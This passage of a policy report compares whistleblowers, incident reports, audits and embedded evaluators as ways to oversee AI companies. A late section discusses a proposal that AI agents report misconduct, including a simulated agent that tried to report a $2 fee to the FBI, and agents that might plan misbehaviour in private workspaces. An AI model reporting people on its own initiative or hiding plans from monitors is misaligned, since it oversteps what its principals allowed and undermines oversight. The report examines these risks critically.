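As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over whole reports. Anthropic's terms for METR turned out better than the people quoted had feared. But a company can withdraw generous terms it has granted, and both companies choose their own evaluators.

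Staffing and time also limit what outside evaluators can do. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He was responding to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, who work inside large banks in bigger teams. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They rated the agents' judgement well below that of human researchers.

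The difference in authority weakens the comparison with banks more than the difference in headcount does. Bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change its conduct, but Anthropic may release a model even if METR publishes a damning report on it.

### How the four compare

The table assumes that each method works roughly as its rules intend.

| | Whistleblowers | Incident reports under SB 53 | Audits | Embedded evaluators |
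|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Their own part of the company, including what managers knew and said | Events that the company classes as incidents | Records and staff covered by the audit | Internal systems, within agreed limits |
| How soon | At any stage, if someone dares to speak | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Usually on a schedule, such as once a year | During development, while the agreement lasts |
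| Independence from the company | They judge for themselves but depend on it for pay | None, because it reports on itself | Limited if it chooses and pays the auditor | Limited, because it chooses them and negotiates the terms |
| Protection of secrets | Strong with an official or lawyer, none with the press | Strong | Strong if the auditor is careful | Strong, sometimes at the cost of publication |
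| Power to compel a remedy | None | None for the office that receives the report; the attorney general can seek penalties for violations | None, unless a law attaches consequences to failure | None |

Whistleblowers are the worst option for protecting secrets because they may go to the press, but outside reviewers also carry security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused through third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR disclosed two security incidents in its 2026 updates, including the theft of a key to public AI models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

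On the bottom row, whistleblowing does no worse than its rivals. Somebody with legal authority has to act on what any of them finds.

### Reviewers need people who will talk

An evaluator at a company with millions of files needs to know where to look. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees tell outside researchers what they're missing.

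Staff may tell a reviewer things they have kept from senior managers, according to research that Homewood and colleagues cite. Employees who are interviewed as part of their job aren't necessarily whistleblowers, but they can have the same reasons to keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues call this self-censorship and divide its causes into three:

1. Psychological: employees fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or doubt that speaking will change anything.
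2. Organisational: they want to keep their high pay, or they belong to a group that tacitly agrees to say nothing. One study found that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward.
3. Legal: they worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or about creating evidence that the company knew of a danger and did nothing.

The shared reward is especially relevant to AI companies, where a successful release can raise the value of everyone's shares. But most of this research comes from other industries, so it can't show how many AI employees hold back concerns.

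After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of them, Jasmine Wang, wrote that the message to remaining staff was clear: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next" (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). An employee who believed her would be unlikely to speak frankly to an auditor. OpenAI denies Wang's claim and has promised to stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

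The rules for Apollo's assessment could make it awkward for an OpenAI employee to raise a concern with an assessor. Suppose an engineer wants to tell an Apollo assessor that her group skipped a safety test. If OpenAI has not pre-approved her, the assessor must involve the company before the two discuss anything of substance. Apollo could publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it by other means. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

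This rule has a sensible basis, since one engineer's remark may be wrong. But the engineer loses the anonymity that would make it safer to speak. If her complaint is about her managers, she might do better to go to the state attorney general.

Better rules could make these conversations safer. Tomek Korbak, another of the dismissed researchers, wants companies to set out clearly how staff may deal with auditors, Hindustan Times reports. Homewood and colleagues, who argue for outside reviews, suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews, plain explanations of what confidentiality agreements allow, and strong protection for whistleblowers. They see that protection as part of what makes a review work.

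Insiders also depend on evaluators, who can test what an insider only suspects and find faults where staff are loyal, frightened or not looking. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often have little time and limited access to models and information. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. If a company uses that freedom to show evaluators very little, an employee may be the only person who can tell them so.

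### AI systems that report misconduct

Evaluation and whistleblowing both rely on people who understand the company's work, and there may be fewer such people as AI systems take over more of the research. An engineer who once read every line of a training program may now read only an agent's summary of it. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, a blog post by astrangeattractor, starts from this problem and proposes that AI systems already working inside AI companies report misconduct they come across.

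In the post's main example, an agent working to speed up a training process discovers that an account outside the company has access to unreleased models. The person who assigned the task arranged this access and switched off the alarms. Telling that person would be useless, so the agent sends the evidence through the company's whistleblowing channel instead. Unlike a human in the same position, the agent has no visa or unvested shares to lose.

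The most obvious danger is false alarms. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* describes an AI agent that ran a vending machine business and, in a simulation, tried to report a $2 fee as a cybercrime. A company could ignore one absurd report, but it might have thousands of agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they carry out 100,000 tasks a day and that 10 of these involve real misconduct. A system that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged one in a thousand innocent tasks would file about 109 reports a day, of which about 100 would be false.

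An agent can reduce such errors by checking before it reports. If somebody removes three safety tests, for instance, the agent could look for replacement tests and the engineers' approval. Each check takes time and computing power away from the task, though, and a human colleague may know an innocent explanation that isn't in any file.

A harder problem is that the company controls the system. It trains the agent, writes its instructions and owns the reporting channel, so executives who wanted to hide something could quietly disable the reporting. An outside channel would be harder to suppress, but a mistaken agent could then send trade secrets to strangers. Employees could also plant false evidence to ruin a rival's career. Agents given private workspaces to record suspicions about their users could also plan their own misbehaviour there, so the author wants other monitors to be able to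 read those workspaces.

The author admits that ordinary AI monitoring might catch most of the same misconduct and that companies have little incentive to adopt the proposal. Anthropic treats such reporting by its models as unintended behaviour. For now, the proposal is best suited to insider theft and sabotage, where the company is the victim and wants to know. It is much less useful when a company wants to hide a danger, which is the case that matters most for AI regulation.

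### Does praising insiders delay regulation?

The most serious objection to whistleblowing as policy is that, even if insiders are often right, it lets politicians claim to have acted on AI by praising brave employees and voting to protect them. Politicians don't have to create an agency, pay for engineers to staff it, or decide when a model is too dangerous to release. A few employees bear the risk instead, and they can be blamed for not speaking up if a disaster follows.

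American politics gives this objection some support. Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill, which would impose few requirements on companies, has supporters in both parties, while Senate talks on a broader safety bill had stalled by late September 2026. If Congress passed only the Grassley bill, officials who heard about a dangerous model still could not stop its release.

There is little evidence that protecting insiders has held back regulation. Congress has passed neither kind of bill, so one can hardly have displaced the other. California put whistleblower protection and incident reporting into the same law. Disclosures have also tended to increase demand for oversight. House Democrats sent OpenAI new questions after the press revealed that warnings about monitoring had been ignored, and Jacob Coxon's resignation added to the pressure on Congress for AI rules. Koch, who helps whistleblowers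 for a living, has publicly argued against letting AI companies police themselves.

The stronger reply from defenders of whistleblowing is that an AI regulator would need informants too. The regulator could demand any document, but it would have to know which of millions to ask for. The Securities and Exchange Commission has subpoenas and specialist staff, and it still pays for tips. If a government built an agency first and protected insiders later, its inspectors would have to rely until then on whatever companies chose to show them.

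Governments need both whistleblower protection and the power to act on warnings, as this reply shows, but they may not create both. The objection therefore still has some force where legislators treat protection as the whole of their AI policy. It applies at least as strongly to embedded evaluators, whom AI companies promote as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. A legislature can avoid this problem by putting both in one bill, so that the official who receives a warning about a dangerous model can also order the company to hold it back.
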